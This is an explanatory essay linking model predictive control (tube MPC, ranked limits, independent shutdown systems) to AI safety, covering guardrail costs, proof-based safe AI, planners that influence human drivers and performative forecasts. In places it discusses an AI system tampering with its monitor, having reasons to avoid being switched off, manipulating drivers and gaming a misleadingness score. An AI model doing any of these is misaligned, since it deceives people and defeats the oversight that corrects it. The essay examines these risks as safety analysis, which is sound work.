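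If we now add a hard limit of 1 on the next output, the controller can no longer choose −1, because the output would go to 3. It has to choose at least 1, which brings the output down to 1. At the next step the delayed effect arrives, and holding the output at 1 takes an action of 4, then 13, then 40 in successive steps. The output stays within its limit until $u$ reaches its own limit, and then no permitted plan is left.

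Nikolaou gives an example in which limiting the output can make the control loop unstable, even with a perfect model. A long enough horizon makes the loop stable if the output has no limit. When the limit applies to the output two steps ahead, deviations can grow by 45% per step if the plan contains one move, and faster if it contains two.

In another of his examples, the model leaves out a short delay. When the output is limited to between −1 and 1, the controller recovers from a sudden disturbance of 1.70, but a disturbance of 1.75 causes oscillations that grow without bound. Tests with disturbances only up to 1.70 would not have revealed this instability. Without the limit, the controller recovers from disturbances of any size.

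#### Ranked limits

When a controller can't satisfy every limit, it has to give some up. Nikolaou notes that finding the best set to relax is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. Engineers can avoid the search by ranking the limits in advance. In two of the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed, PFC and HIECON, the controller drops low-ranked hard output limits when it can't meet them all. DMC-plus ranks variables when it picks steady targets, optimizing the most important ones first and then keeping their forecast paths fixed while it deals with the rest.

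Suppose a reactor needs at least 7 units of cooling to stay below its maximum temperature, but its product becomes too thick with more than 5. With equal quadratic penalties for violating the two limits, the controller chooses 6 and breaks both. If the temperature limit takes priority, it chooses 7, which keeps the reactor safe but spoils some of the product.

Whoever ranks the limits must judge which harm is worse before knowing the circumstances. This is manageable for a few dozen temperatures and pressures, but harder for an office assistant that may have to choose between missing a deadline and sharing a confidential file, because the right choice depends on which deadline and which file.

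### Leaving room for error

Recursive feasibility means that if a permitted plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. The usual proof works only if the plant moves exactly as the model predicts. Suppose the model predicts that a car traveling at 20 m/s can stop in 40 meters, and the car is exactly 40 meters from a wall. If its brakes are 1% weaker than the model assumes, it hits the wall at 2 m/s.

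Robust tube MPC restores the guarantee by leaving a margin. The controller plans as if there were no errors, but under tighter limits than the real ones, and a simple feedback rule keeps the real plant close to the plan. As long as the errors stay within an assumed bound, the plant stays inside a band around the plan, called the tube. If the temperature limit is 100 degrees and the real temperature can differ from the plan by at most 3 degrees, the planned temperature has to stay at or below 97.

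The figure of 3 degrees comes from a calculation. Let the temperature follow

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k+w_k,\qquad |w_k|\le 1.5,$$

where $w_k$ stands for everything the model leaves out. If $z_k$ is the planned temperature and $v_k$ the planned action, the controller applies $u_k=v_k-0.5(x_k-z_k)$. The difference $e_k=x_k-z_k$ then follows

$$e_{k+1}=0.5\,e_k+w_k .$$

If every disturbance pushes upward by the full 1.5, the difference grows from 1.5 to 2.25 to 2.625 and so on, but never exceeds $1.5/(1-0.5)=3$. Without the feedback rule, the disturbances would add up, and the margin ten steps ahead would have to be 15 degrees.

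The feedback uses up to 1.5 units of the input, so the plan must leave those free as well. If the controller can change the temperature by 10 degrees per step, the plan may use only 8.5. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance* notes that engineers compute such margins once, in advance, so a linear controller with a tube takes no longer to run than one without.

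In full, the guarantee for this example is that the temperature never exceeds 100, and a permitted plan exists at every step, provided that:

- the effects missing from the model never exceed 1.5 degrees in one step;
- the controller knows the temperature exactly, or the margin also covers the measurement error;
- the heating and cooling equipment carries out each command;
- the plan ends in a set of states where a known safe action can keep the plant, whatever the permitted errors do;
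- a permitted plan exists when the controller starts.

If the missing effects can reach 2 degrees, the difference can reach 4 degrees and the temperature can reach 101. The proof then no longer applies to this plant, though it is still valid.

Published theorems have the same form. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) proves that if a permitted plan exists when the controller switches on, and the model's error stays within an assumed bound, then a permitted plan exists at every later step and the state stays within its limits. The inputs are also guaranteed to stay within range if a further inequality holds. If it doesn't, the engineers have to check the inputs on the running system.

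Such a guarantee is stronger than a record of successful tests. The one in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) covers every starting point in a set and every possible sequence of disturbances within the bound, which no number of simulated flights could cover. But if the bound is large, there may be no safe set. If the temperature in the example also had to stay above 96, a margin of 3 on each side would require the planned temperature to be both above 99 and below 97, which is impossible.

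According to *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems* (2026), planning for the worst case usually makes the margins excessive, and the controller may find no permitted plan. Adaptive versions start with a wide bound and tighten it as measurements come in. When engineers learn part of the guarantee from data, the guarantee may hold only with a certain probability. *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026) proves recursive feasibility at a stated level of confidence, and can make it certain only by using a smaller terminal set.

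#### A data center and a racing car

*Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (Liu, Figini and Paolone, 2026) uses a tube to decide how much battery power to hold in reserve. The simulated data center uses up to about 50 kW and has solar panels and a 40 kW battery. An upper controller plans every 15 minutes how much power to take from the grid, and a lower controller uses the battery every minute to make up for passing clouds and changes in computing load. If the forecast could be wrong by 5 kW, the lower controller reserves 99% of that, so the plan may charge the battery at no more than 35.05 kW.

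For a clear day in April 2026, three standard deviations of the error in grid power were 0.08 kW with the lower controller and about 6.2 kW without it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the tube and how much from correcting every minute instead of every 15.

The error bounds come from forecast intervals that the software recalculates each minute. A new interval can be wider than the last, which may rule out a plan that was permitted a minute earlier, so Liu and colleagues don't claim recursive feasibility. If the reserve grows larger than the battery's full power, the planned charging drops to zero. The controller then keeps the battery, which is an input, within its limit and accepts a larger error in grid power, which is an output.

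*Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann, 2026) assumes that a simulated racing car's peak sideways tire force is within 2.5% of the model's value and that other unmodeled forces stay within 150 newtons. The paper keeps the tire range narrow so that the controller doesn't become too cautious, but a damp patch of road could easily push the force outside that range. The paper also softens the limits on the car's position on the track and on its combined acceleration, so that the optimizer always has a solution. In the simulation, the tube was widest, and so added the most caution, where a controller without one would have broken its limits.

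Choosing the assumed bound is therefore partly a decision about how much performance to give up. An engineer can defend a bound of 2.5% or 5 kW with tire tests or weather records. A general predictor that forecasts the result of sending an email or running a program has no comparable bound. A low average error rate can't replace one, because a large search tends to find the rare plans that the predictor gets wrong.

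### Why plants run at their limits

A process plant usually earns the most when it operates where several limits meet, so a good controller keeps it close to those limits much of the time. This makes mistakes in the limits more serious.

Suppose the temperature limit is 100 degrees, and loose control lets the temperature vary with a standard deviation of 3. Operators who accept exceeding the limit about 2% of the time will aim for 94. A predictive controller reduces the standard deviation to 1, so they can aim for 98 at the same risk and earn more. But if someone miscalculated and the true safe limit is 97, the temperature exceeds it about 16% of the time under loose control and about 84% of the time under the predictive controller.

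*Sensitivity-Based Tube NMPC for Cooperative Aerial Structures Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) found the same tendency in cooperating aerial vehicles, where the controller without a tube flew almost exactly at its limit in trial after trial. Adding a tube substantially reduced the failures caused by model errors but took more computing time and didn't consistently improve tracking.

The same thing would happen to a company that used an argmax loop to send as many advertisements as possible while keeping forecast complaints below 1 in 1,000. The loop would choose a plan forecast to produce very nearly 1 complaint per 1,000. If annoyed customers usually leave without complaining, that limit is too loose. A cautious marketing department might never find this out, because it would stay well below the limit.

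### Protection that doesn't use the forecast

Refineries rely on protections beneath the MPC controller, rather than on its limits, to prevent explosions. These protections include alarms, operators, a separate safety shutdown system and mechanical devices such as relief valves. A relief valve needs no computer, electricity or forecast. A spring holds it shut until the pressure in the vessel is high enough to push it open and let some of the contents escape.

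IEC 61511 is the international standard for shutdown systems in the process industries. Engineers who follow it estimate how often ordinary control would let a hazard develop, then decide how reliable the extra protection must be. The standard grades protective functions by how often they may fail when needed. The range is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times at level 1, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 at level 2, and ten times lower with each further level. A shutdown function normally has its own sensors, logic and valves. Engineers may credit the ordinary control system, including any predictive controller, with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

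This calculation depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose the controller lets the pressure get too high once in 10 years, and the shutdown system and the relief valve each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the vessel bursts about once in 100,000 years. Now suppose a sensor that reads too low causes one in ten of these pressure rises, and the shutdown system uses the same sensor. In those cases only the relief valve can prevent a burst, so overall the vessel bursts about once in 9,000 years.

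Google's cooling software had a similar arrangement, with separate checks in the local control system and the old rules as a backup. Some AI agents can also have outside limits. For example, a bank can decline any payment above a set amount, whatever the agent forecasts, and the agent can't raise that amount unless someone has given it access to the account settings.

A relief valve works because high pressure bursts the vessel, pressure is easy to sense, and venting is nearly always safer than an explosion. But if an agent writes a persuasive lie, no sensor detects the damage as it happens, and stopping the agent doesn't change what readers now believe.

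### LeCun's guardrails and the cost function

In his 2026 lecture, LeCun proposed building safety into the planner. His system searches for actions "so as to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails". For a plan of $N$ steps, his diagram amounts to

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\; C(s_N)+\sum_{k=1}^{N} G(s_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the forecast state after step $k$, $C$ is the task cost and $G$ the guardrail cost. He also describes planning at several levels. A plan to fly to Paris sets the subgoal of reaching the airport, which in turn sets the subgoal of finding a taxi, and each level has its own guardrails.

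LeCun's slides describe the guardrails both as constraints and as costs, which are different things in MPC. If the planner adds a guardrail cost to the task cost, the guardrail is only a soft limit, and the planner can choose a plan that breaks it if the task cost is low enough.

His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, explains in more detail where the costs come from. It proposes an "intrinsic cost" that the system can't change, and a trainable critic that predicts this cost for future states. The intrinsic cost might include drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, along with others meant to make the system care about people.

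Skeptics of the design object that writing this cost function is the unsolved problem. Nobody can write a formula for human wellbeing, so designers would probably train a network on situations that people had rated. The planner would then search through unrated situations, some very unlike the examples. A network that had learned to recognize contented people from video might give an excellent score to a ward of sedated, smiling patients. The critic can add another error by mispredicting the score an imagined situation would get. Fixing the intrinsic cost keeps the system from rewriting it but also preserves any mistakes in it.

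Hunger and curiosity are also a problem because they give the system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A system without them would still have those reasons if its goal were to design better solar cells.

One reply to the critics proposes a monitor that records how much of each plan's score comes from concern for people and how much from other drives. If a plan depended more heavily on the other drives than is usual in its context, the system would change its settings and plan again. The reply also suggests training parts of the system's critic module to judge plans by the standards of ethics and the sciences, and updating the world model slowly enough for people to keep up. It concedes that the monitor could fail and that the system might tamper with it. The critics answered that nobody knows what code would implement these ideas.

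The monitor also has the same weakness as a shutdown system that shares the controller's sensor. If the cost function wrongly rates the sedated ward as good for people, the plan to sedate the patients appears to come almost entirely from concern for people, and the monitor does not flag it. A useful check would need other evidence of the patients' condition, such as a doctor's report from a visit.

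### Proofs about a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed a stricter approach with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system's actions meet the specification in the world model.

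Tube MPC is a small working example. Its world model is an equation with an error of at most 1.5 degrees, its specification is a limit of 100 degrees, and its proof is the calculation that keeps the plan below 97. The proof depends on the 1.5-degree error bound being correct, and a more general system would need a defensible error bound for everything its actions might affect.

ARIA, a British government research agency, funded a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. In the original plan, people would write and review the world models and specifications with help from AI assistants, and another part of the programme would develop the machine learning to support a general-purpose workflow. In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting teams for the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed (ARIA, 2025). The programme's leaders had concluded from the last four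 or five frontier models that many of the abilities they wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part as cancelled.

ARIA still aims to build a mathematical toolkit for assuring AI systems, and expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* sets out hopes for later uses in balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials, with benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. So far there appears to be no public demonstration of a general predictor acting in any of these fields under a mathematical guarantee.

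Software and chips are sensible places to start with proofs, because a program's behavior follows from its code and the specification can often be exact. If AI systems become good enough at writing proofs, that step may stop being the difficult one. For a clinical trial, someone would still have to describe, with a bound on the error, how patients respond to a drug nobody has tested on them.

### Which harms can become limits

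Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tried writing harms as limits for agents built on language models. They define a margin $\ell(s)$ that is positive while the situation $s$ is safe and negative once the harm has happened. For a shopping agent, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. For a driving agent, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. A small language model then learns to estimate

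$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\;\ell(s_t),$$

the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe, where $\pi$ is a policy for choosing actions. If $V$ is negative, the agent can no longer avoid the harm. The guardrail steps in before that point and replaces the agent's action with a safer one.

In one shopping test, the cart held seven items worth about $470, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove only five items before checkout. An ordinary agent left a $102 item in the cart and went well over budget. The guardrail met the budget from seven of eight starting carts. So did GPT-4o, a much larger 2024 model, without special training. A payment system that refused any charge above $50 would have kept to the budget every time, though the customer might have received nothing.

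Refusing to act isn't safe in a moving car, so the guardrail needs a good recovery action. The learned guardrail, which read a text description of the road, brought a simulated car safely to its goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A version that received the exact positions failed in 13%. The guardrail also overestimated its ability to recover. Of the actions after which its recovery failed, it had classified 44% as safe. Pandya and colleagues note that training requires a simulator that reliably reports harm, which many tasks lack, and that each guardrail covers only the limits it was trained on.

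Both harms were good candidates for limits. The predictor can represent the quantity, and someone can measure it without asking the predictor, soon enough to act on the result. Other harms meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Harm | Quantity to limit | Who could measure it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| An agent overspends | Total payments | The bank, before each payment goes through |
| A robot hits someone | Distance to the nearest person | A separate sensor, many times a second |
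| Customer records leak | Records sent outside the company | A network filter, unless the agent has disguised them |
| A sales message misleads readers | Share of readers who come to believe something false | A survey, perhaps weeks later |
| A company loses its customers' trust | No agreed quantity | Cancellations give a late and partial sign |

A quantity that people can measure may still be missing from the predictor. A planner using LeWorldModel could not enforce a limit on how far a cube may turn, because the model's representation kept the cube's position but hardly any of its orientation. Conversely, a language model may well represent whether a reader would feel misled, but nobody can measure this independently and compare the result with a limit.

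To limit misleading messages, designers will probably use a substitute measure, such as another model's estimate of how misleading a message is, and require a score below 0.1. The software can reliably enforce that threshold, but a message can score below 0.1 and still be misleading. If exaggeration sells, a loop that writes messages under this limit will tend to choose ones that score just below 0.1, including misleading ones that the other model has underrated.

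## Controlled systems that contain people or other optimizers

In the standard MPC model, $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$, the plant responds to the action but not to the forecast. A furnace warms up when a valve opens, whatever temperature the controller predicted, and engineers can improve the forecast without changing the furnace.

People complicate model predictive control in two ways. Like a furnace, they respond to the controller's actions, but their response depends on their own aims and what they expect the controller to do next. For example, a driver may brake when an automated car cuts in. People may also respond to the forecast itself, if someone shows it to them. When an app predicts a traffic jam, a driver may leave the highway and help prevent the jam.

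### A car that plans around a driver's reactions

Planners for self-driving cars traditionally forecast where other cars will go and then stay out of their way. As *INTERACT* (2026) explains, such a planner assumes that nobody will react to it. This makes it too cautious, and in the extreme case it never moves, which engineers call the frozen robot problem. A car waiting to join a dense lane may never find a gap, because the gap would open only if the car started to move over.

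Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put the other driver's reaction into the forecast. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives the method in full. It treats the human driver as someone who maximizes a reward $R_H$, a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars. The researchers found the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's aims from their behavior, using recordings from a driving simulator. If the automated car follows plan $u_R$ from state $x_0$, the model predicts that the human will respond with

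$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H).$$

The car then picks the plan that is best for its own reward $R_R$, given that response:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big).$$

As in any MPC loop, the car carries out the first step and plans again.

A real encounter between drivers is a game in which each reasons about the other. Solving that game takes too long, and Sadigh adds that people don't solve games in everyday tasks. The method therefore treats the car as the leader and the human as the follower. It also assumes that the horizon is short enough for the human to guess the car's plan correctly.

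The optimizer improves a plan by following the derivative

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

The term before the plus sign is the direct effect of the car's own movement. The product after it is the effect through the human, which is how much the human's behavior matters to the car's reward times how much the car's plan changes that behavior. The product is zero if the forecast treats the human as a moving obstacle that doesn't react to the car. Once the forecast includes reactions, the optimizer uses them like any other way to raise the reward. This happens even if nobody gave the car the aim of influencing people, as long as its reward depends on something they do, such as leaving a gap.

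Suppose the car loses 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for a crash. Waiting for a gap takes 8 seconds, and merging now takes 2. If the car forecasts that the driver behind will keep going, merging means a crash, so it waits. If it forecasts a 0.1% chance that the driver fails to brake, the expected loss from merging is $2+1=3$ points, so it cuts in. Braking delays the driver behind by 6 seconds, but the car's score doesn't include that delay.

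#### What the drivers did

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner by adding a term to the car's reward that favored a particular effect on the human, such as a penalty on the human's speed. They did not specify how to achieve the effect or hand-code any signals. The optimizer found the methods in the table below. The car also merged in front of a human simply to reach its own goal faster.

Ten licensed drivers then encountered the car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The $F$ and $\chi^2$ statistics measure the car's effect relative to chance variation, and larger values mean stronger evidence of an effect.

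| Desired effect | What the car did | Result with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the human down | Merged in front | Lower speed, $F(1,160)=228.54$, $p<0.0001$ |
| Move the human left or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved the intended way, $F(2,227)=55.58$, $p<0.0001$ |
| Let the human cross first | Backed up slightly at an intersection | More humans crossed first, $\chi^2(1,129)=106.41$, $p<0.0001$ |

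The drivers moved in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted. The study is good evidence that a crude model of people is enough to influence them for a few seconds in a simple simulator. But it involved only ten people and one human-driven car at a time, and it doesn't show what drivers do once they know how the autonomous car behaves. Someone who learns that the car backs up at intersections may stop giving way to it.

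### Later work on interactive driving

Later researchers mostly kept the car's influence on drivers and tried to make it better informed or safer. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car also runs small experiments on drivers, such as inching forward at an intersection to find out whether the other driver is paying attention. These experiments identified drivers' styles significantly better than passive observation did. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler long-range game to value the position the car reaches at the end of its short plan, much as a chess program uses stored values. In that game, the car and the human driver can influence each other.

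A planner that forecasts people's reactions can also become too aggressive, because it predicts that everyone else will make room. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) compared five planners in a simulated merge from an on-ramp. All five used the same learned traffic predictor and the same kind of MPC search. Each attempted the merge 20 times among simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

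| How the planner forecast the other cars | Crashes | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Without regard to its own plan | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Given its previous plan | 25% | 7.8 s |
| Given each candidate plan, using only the likeliest reaction | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Given each candidate plan, using several reactions with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s |
| Given each candidate plan, using several reactions and updating their probabilities along the plan | 0% | 8.3 s |

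Mustafa and colleagues attribute the crash rates of 15% to 25% to forecasts that overestimated how willing others were to yield. In the merging example, if the driver behind actually fails to brake 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty for merging is 12 points, and the car should have waited. The fifth planner, which is their own, had no crashes in 20 attempts, which is encouraging but consistent with a true crash rate as high as about 14%.

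The improved planner influences people at least as much as the earlier one. It tends to favor moving assertively into a lane because this can force the other driver to reveal whether they will yield, which lowers the forecast risk of a collision.

The training data may add to the optimism, although Mustafa and colleagues didn't test this. Human drivers often merge after seeing a sign that another driver will let them in. As with plant records, a predictor trained on recordings of these drivers may therefore overestimate how often others will make room for a car that merges without such a sign.

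Evidence from real people is still scarce. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) finds a substantial gap between developing these controllers and studying how human drivers interact with automated cars. *Driving is a Game* (2025), which presents a planner that reacts to other drivers and influences them, acknowledges that simulated traffic covers only some of the ways people behave.

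Researchers also disagree about how to describe the influence, though the optimization is much the same in each case. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) makes influence a design goal and uses probing moves that "gently bias human decisions toward cooperative outcomes". According to *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024), a car that plans the way Sadigh's does can end up learning to manipulate the driver by cutting them off, blocking them or leaving them space.

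### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is performative if publishing or using it changes the outcome it describes. In the notation of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of outcomes after someone deploys the predictor $\theta$. If $\ell(z,\theta)$ is the predictor's loss on outcome $z$, its performative risk is

$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z,\theta)\big].$$

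The predictor appears twice, because it determines both the forecasts and the outcomes. A predictor $\theta_S$ is performatively stable if no other predictor would do better on the outcomes that $\theta_S$ produces:

$$\theta_S=\arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\big[\ell(z,\theta)\big].$$

A performative optimum minimizes $PR$ itself, accounting for how the choice of predictor changes the outcomes. *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2026) notes that stable points and optima generally differ. It looks for stable points because nobody knows in advance how the outcomes will respond.

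Suppose an agency publishes the probability $p$ that a bank will fail. Worried depositors withdraw their money, so the true probability becomes $q=0.1+0.8p$. If a failure counts as 1 and survival as 0, the expected squared error of the forecast is $q(1-q)+(q-p)^2$.

| Published probability | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

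The only stable forecast is 50%. It matches the true probability exactly, but it has the largest error of any forecast because the two outcomes are then equally likely. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have the smallest error because they make the outcome easier to predict. Their errors are equal, although the bank will probably survive after one and fail after the other.

An agency that starts at 0% and keeps publishing the latest true probability will move to 10%, then 18%, then 24.4%, and eventually approach 50%. A system that learns from the errors of its own published forecasts could instead learn to publish extreme forecasts. If the agency cares only about saving the bank, it will publish 0%, even though the true probability will then be 10%.

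People's response to a forecast is also less fixed than a valve's effect on a furnace. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it depends on factors including how the prediction is presented or explained, how much time people have, and which actions are open to them. Redesigning an app could change the 0.8 in the bank example even if the predictor stayed the same.

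### Many controllers and one price forecast

The same problem can occur when many optimizers use one forecast, even if no human reads it. Suppose 4,000 buildings each have a battery that needs an hour of charging at 10 kW, for a total of 40 MW. Their controllers can charge the batteries at 2 a.m., when other demand is 60 MW, or at 3 a.m., when it is 50 MW. The price in dollars per megawatt-hour equals total demand in megawatts.

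Before anyone installs the batteries, the price is \$60 at 2 a.m. and \$50 at 3 a.m. Every controller receives these prices as its forecast and chooses 3 a.m., which raises that hour's price to \$90. The next night's forecast repeats the latest prices, \$60 and \$90, so every battery charges at 2 a.m., and the prices become \$100 and \$50. From then on the batteries switch hours every night and the forecast is wrong by \$40 in both hours, even though each controller solves its own problem correctly. If the batteries drew 15 MW at 2 a.m. and 25 MW at 3 a.m., both prices would be \$75.

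A gentler response can prevent the swings. Let $g$ be the forecast price at 2 a.m. minus the forecast price at 3 a.m., and suppose the controllers put $20+sg$ megawatts of charging in the later hour. The actual price difference is then

$$(80-sg)-(70+sg)=10-2sg .$$

If each forecast repeats the last price difference, the forecasts settle only when $s$ is below 0.5. With $s=0.25$ they settle at \$6.67. With $s=1$ they run 10, −10, 30, and the swings grow until all the batteries again charge in the same hour. A forecast of \$3.33 would still prove correct, but repeating the last difference doesn't lead to it. If each forecast instead moves only halfway toward the latest difference, the forecasts run 10, 0, 5, 2.5, 3.75 and converge on \$3.33.

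The stable forecast still doesn't give the best outcome. If prices reflect the cost of generating one more unit, the total cost is lowest when demand is equal in both hours. With $s=0.25$, the grid operator can equalize demand by announcing a price difference of \$20, but the actual difference is then zero. The operator could get the same result without a false forecast by assigning each battery an hour.

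*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyzed a similar loop in which households pay the wholesale price. The operator doesn't know how households will react, so it forecasts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one. It then sets the price at the marginal cost of supplying that amount. A high price lowers demand, which lowers the next price, which raises demand again.

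They proved that this market is stable if demand is always less price-elastic than supply. Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. If the elasticities are constant at 0.4 for demand and 0.5 for supply, a small price deviation changes sign and shrinks by a fifth at each interval. If demand's elasticity is 0.6 instead, the deviation grows by a fifth at each interval. With the five-minute intervals that most US markets used at the time, it would double in about 20 minutes.

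The model leaves out congested power lines and limits on generators. It also assumes ample reserves and that no buyer or seller is large enough to set the price. Roozbehani and colleagues present the result as a reason to test pricing designs in advance. They add that a suitable control law can steady the market, though such laws differ in how much efficiency and reliability they sacrifice. They also warn that batteries and automated demand make the market less stable by making households more responsive to price, and this warning applies directly to predictive controllers.

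### When people adapt to the controller

People can also adapt to a controller's general policy. Pedestrians who learn that automated cars always stop may step into the road more often. Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, model this kind of adaptation as

$$x_{t+1}=(A+\Delta_t)\,x_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a disturbance and $\Delta_t$ is a random change in the plant whose distribution depends on the policy. A performatively stable controller is the best one for the plant that its own use produces.

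For plants that settle strongly by themselves or under a fixed feedback rule, Cai and colleagues prove that exactly one such controller exists if the policy's influence on the plant, summed over the horizon, is small enough. In an unstable plant, later steps amplify early changes, so their condition requires the influence to be smaller in the early steps. They also prove that repeatedly adjusting the policy on fresh data finds the stable controller, with the expected squared distance from it falling in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ adjustments.

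The proofs assume that the changes in the plant are bounded, average to zero, and are independent from one step to the next. Pedestrians who grow steadily bolder would violate the last assumption. The numerical tests were about investment risk, where a famous investor's strategy can change how stock prices move. A stable result may also be a poor one, such as a street where people always step out and cars hardly move.

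Adaptation can undermine safety limits too. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies limits of the form

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big(g(x,\xi)\le\gamma\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

which require a quantity $g$, such as a measure of harm, to stay below $\gamma$ with high probability. The probability $\mathbb{P}_x$ depends on the decision $x$. A braking rule that meets the limit in a trial might break it a year later, once pedestrians have adapted, so engineers would have to keep measuring the risk after deployment.

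### Predictors that mostly forecast people

A refinery controller's model can leave people out, but a general predictor often has to include them. If the predictor left out how customers react to a shop's prices, it would predict the same sales at any price, and an argmax loop would keep raising the price. Once the predictor includes those reactions, the loop can exploit them, as in the earlier renewal notice example.

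When many people use the same predictor, the problem of the batteries also arises. If thousands of people's assistants recommend the same quiet road, it will get busy. The predictor would have to forecast the effect of its own advice, and records from before people used it contain no examples of that effect.

One answer is that designers can model influence and penalize it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that better models of people were turning automated cars from too cautious to too aggressive. They added a penalty to the car's cost:

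$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;C_H-C_H^{\text{alt}}\big).$$

Here $C_H$ is the human driver's cost under the car's plan, $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is their cost in a reference case, and $\lambda$ is the weight on courtesy. In the merging example, the human driver loses 6 seconds. With $\lambda=1$, merging has a cost of $3+6=9$ points and waiting has a cost of 8, so the car waits. In simulations, cars with this penalty left larger gaps or merged behind the human. The penalty also brought the model's predictions closer to recordings of real drivers, which suggests that people already drive with some courtesy.

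The result can depend on the reference case. Sun and colleagues simulated a human turning right as an automated car approached from the left. If the reference was a road without the car, or with the car acting only to help the human, the car gave way. If the reference was the car continuing as before, the car went first, because the human would have had to slow down anyway. To choose a reference, the designer has to decide what other drivers are entitled to expect.

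*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) sets a condition on influence instead of penalizing it. While a simulated robot and a person handle objects together, the robot may influence the person by any amount, but only when it has a backup action that keeps the person safe. Designers can also measure influence directly. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) forecasts one driver's behavior with and without information about another driver's plan, and uses the average difference between the forecasts as a score. A designer could cap this score, but a cap would restrict helpful warnings as well as intimidation.

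Some influence on people is beneficial. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes automated cars that take longer routes to relieve congestion. In traffic simulations, the average delay in the best arrangement with such cars was a quarter of the delay in the worst arrangement in which everyone chose selfishly.

These methods suit driving because a car affects others mainly through its position and speed, and designers can express much of the harm as lost time, discomfort or crash risk. Sun and colleagues even assume that the car has access to the human's cost function. The harm from written advice is harder to quantify. People ask for advice partly to change their minds, so the opinion they would have held without it isn't an obvious baseline for measuring harm. The predictor would also have to estimate the harm, and a strong search can select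 advice whose harm the predictor underestimates.

For some kinds of advice, the designer can avoid the problem by changing the score. The influence term in the derivative above is a product of two factors, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Ignoring people's reactions sets one factor to zero but makes the forecast less accurate. Scoring an answer on its correctness, whether or not the reader believes it or acts on it, sets the other to zero without changing the forecast. This works for a translation or a tax calculation, as long as correctness isn't measured by the reader's approval, but not for selling, negotiating or campaigning, where success means changing what people do.

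## Whether a predictive controller is a goal-directed agent

Engineers talk about controllers as if they had goals, and might say that one "wants" to keep a reactor cool. Whether a predictive controller is an agent matters because many worries about advanced AI concern agents, meaning systems that pursue goals and might therefore resist attempts to stop or correct them. If it is an agent, industry has been running thousands of agents for decades and turning them off at will; otherwise, that record is weaker evidence about AI systems that are agents.

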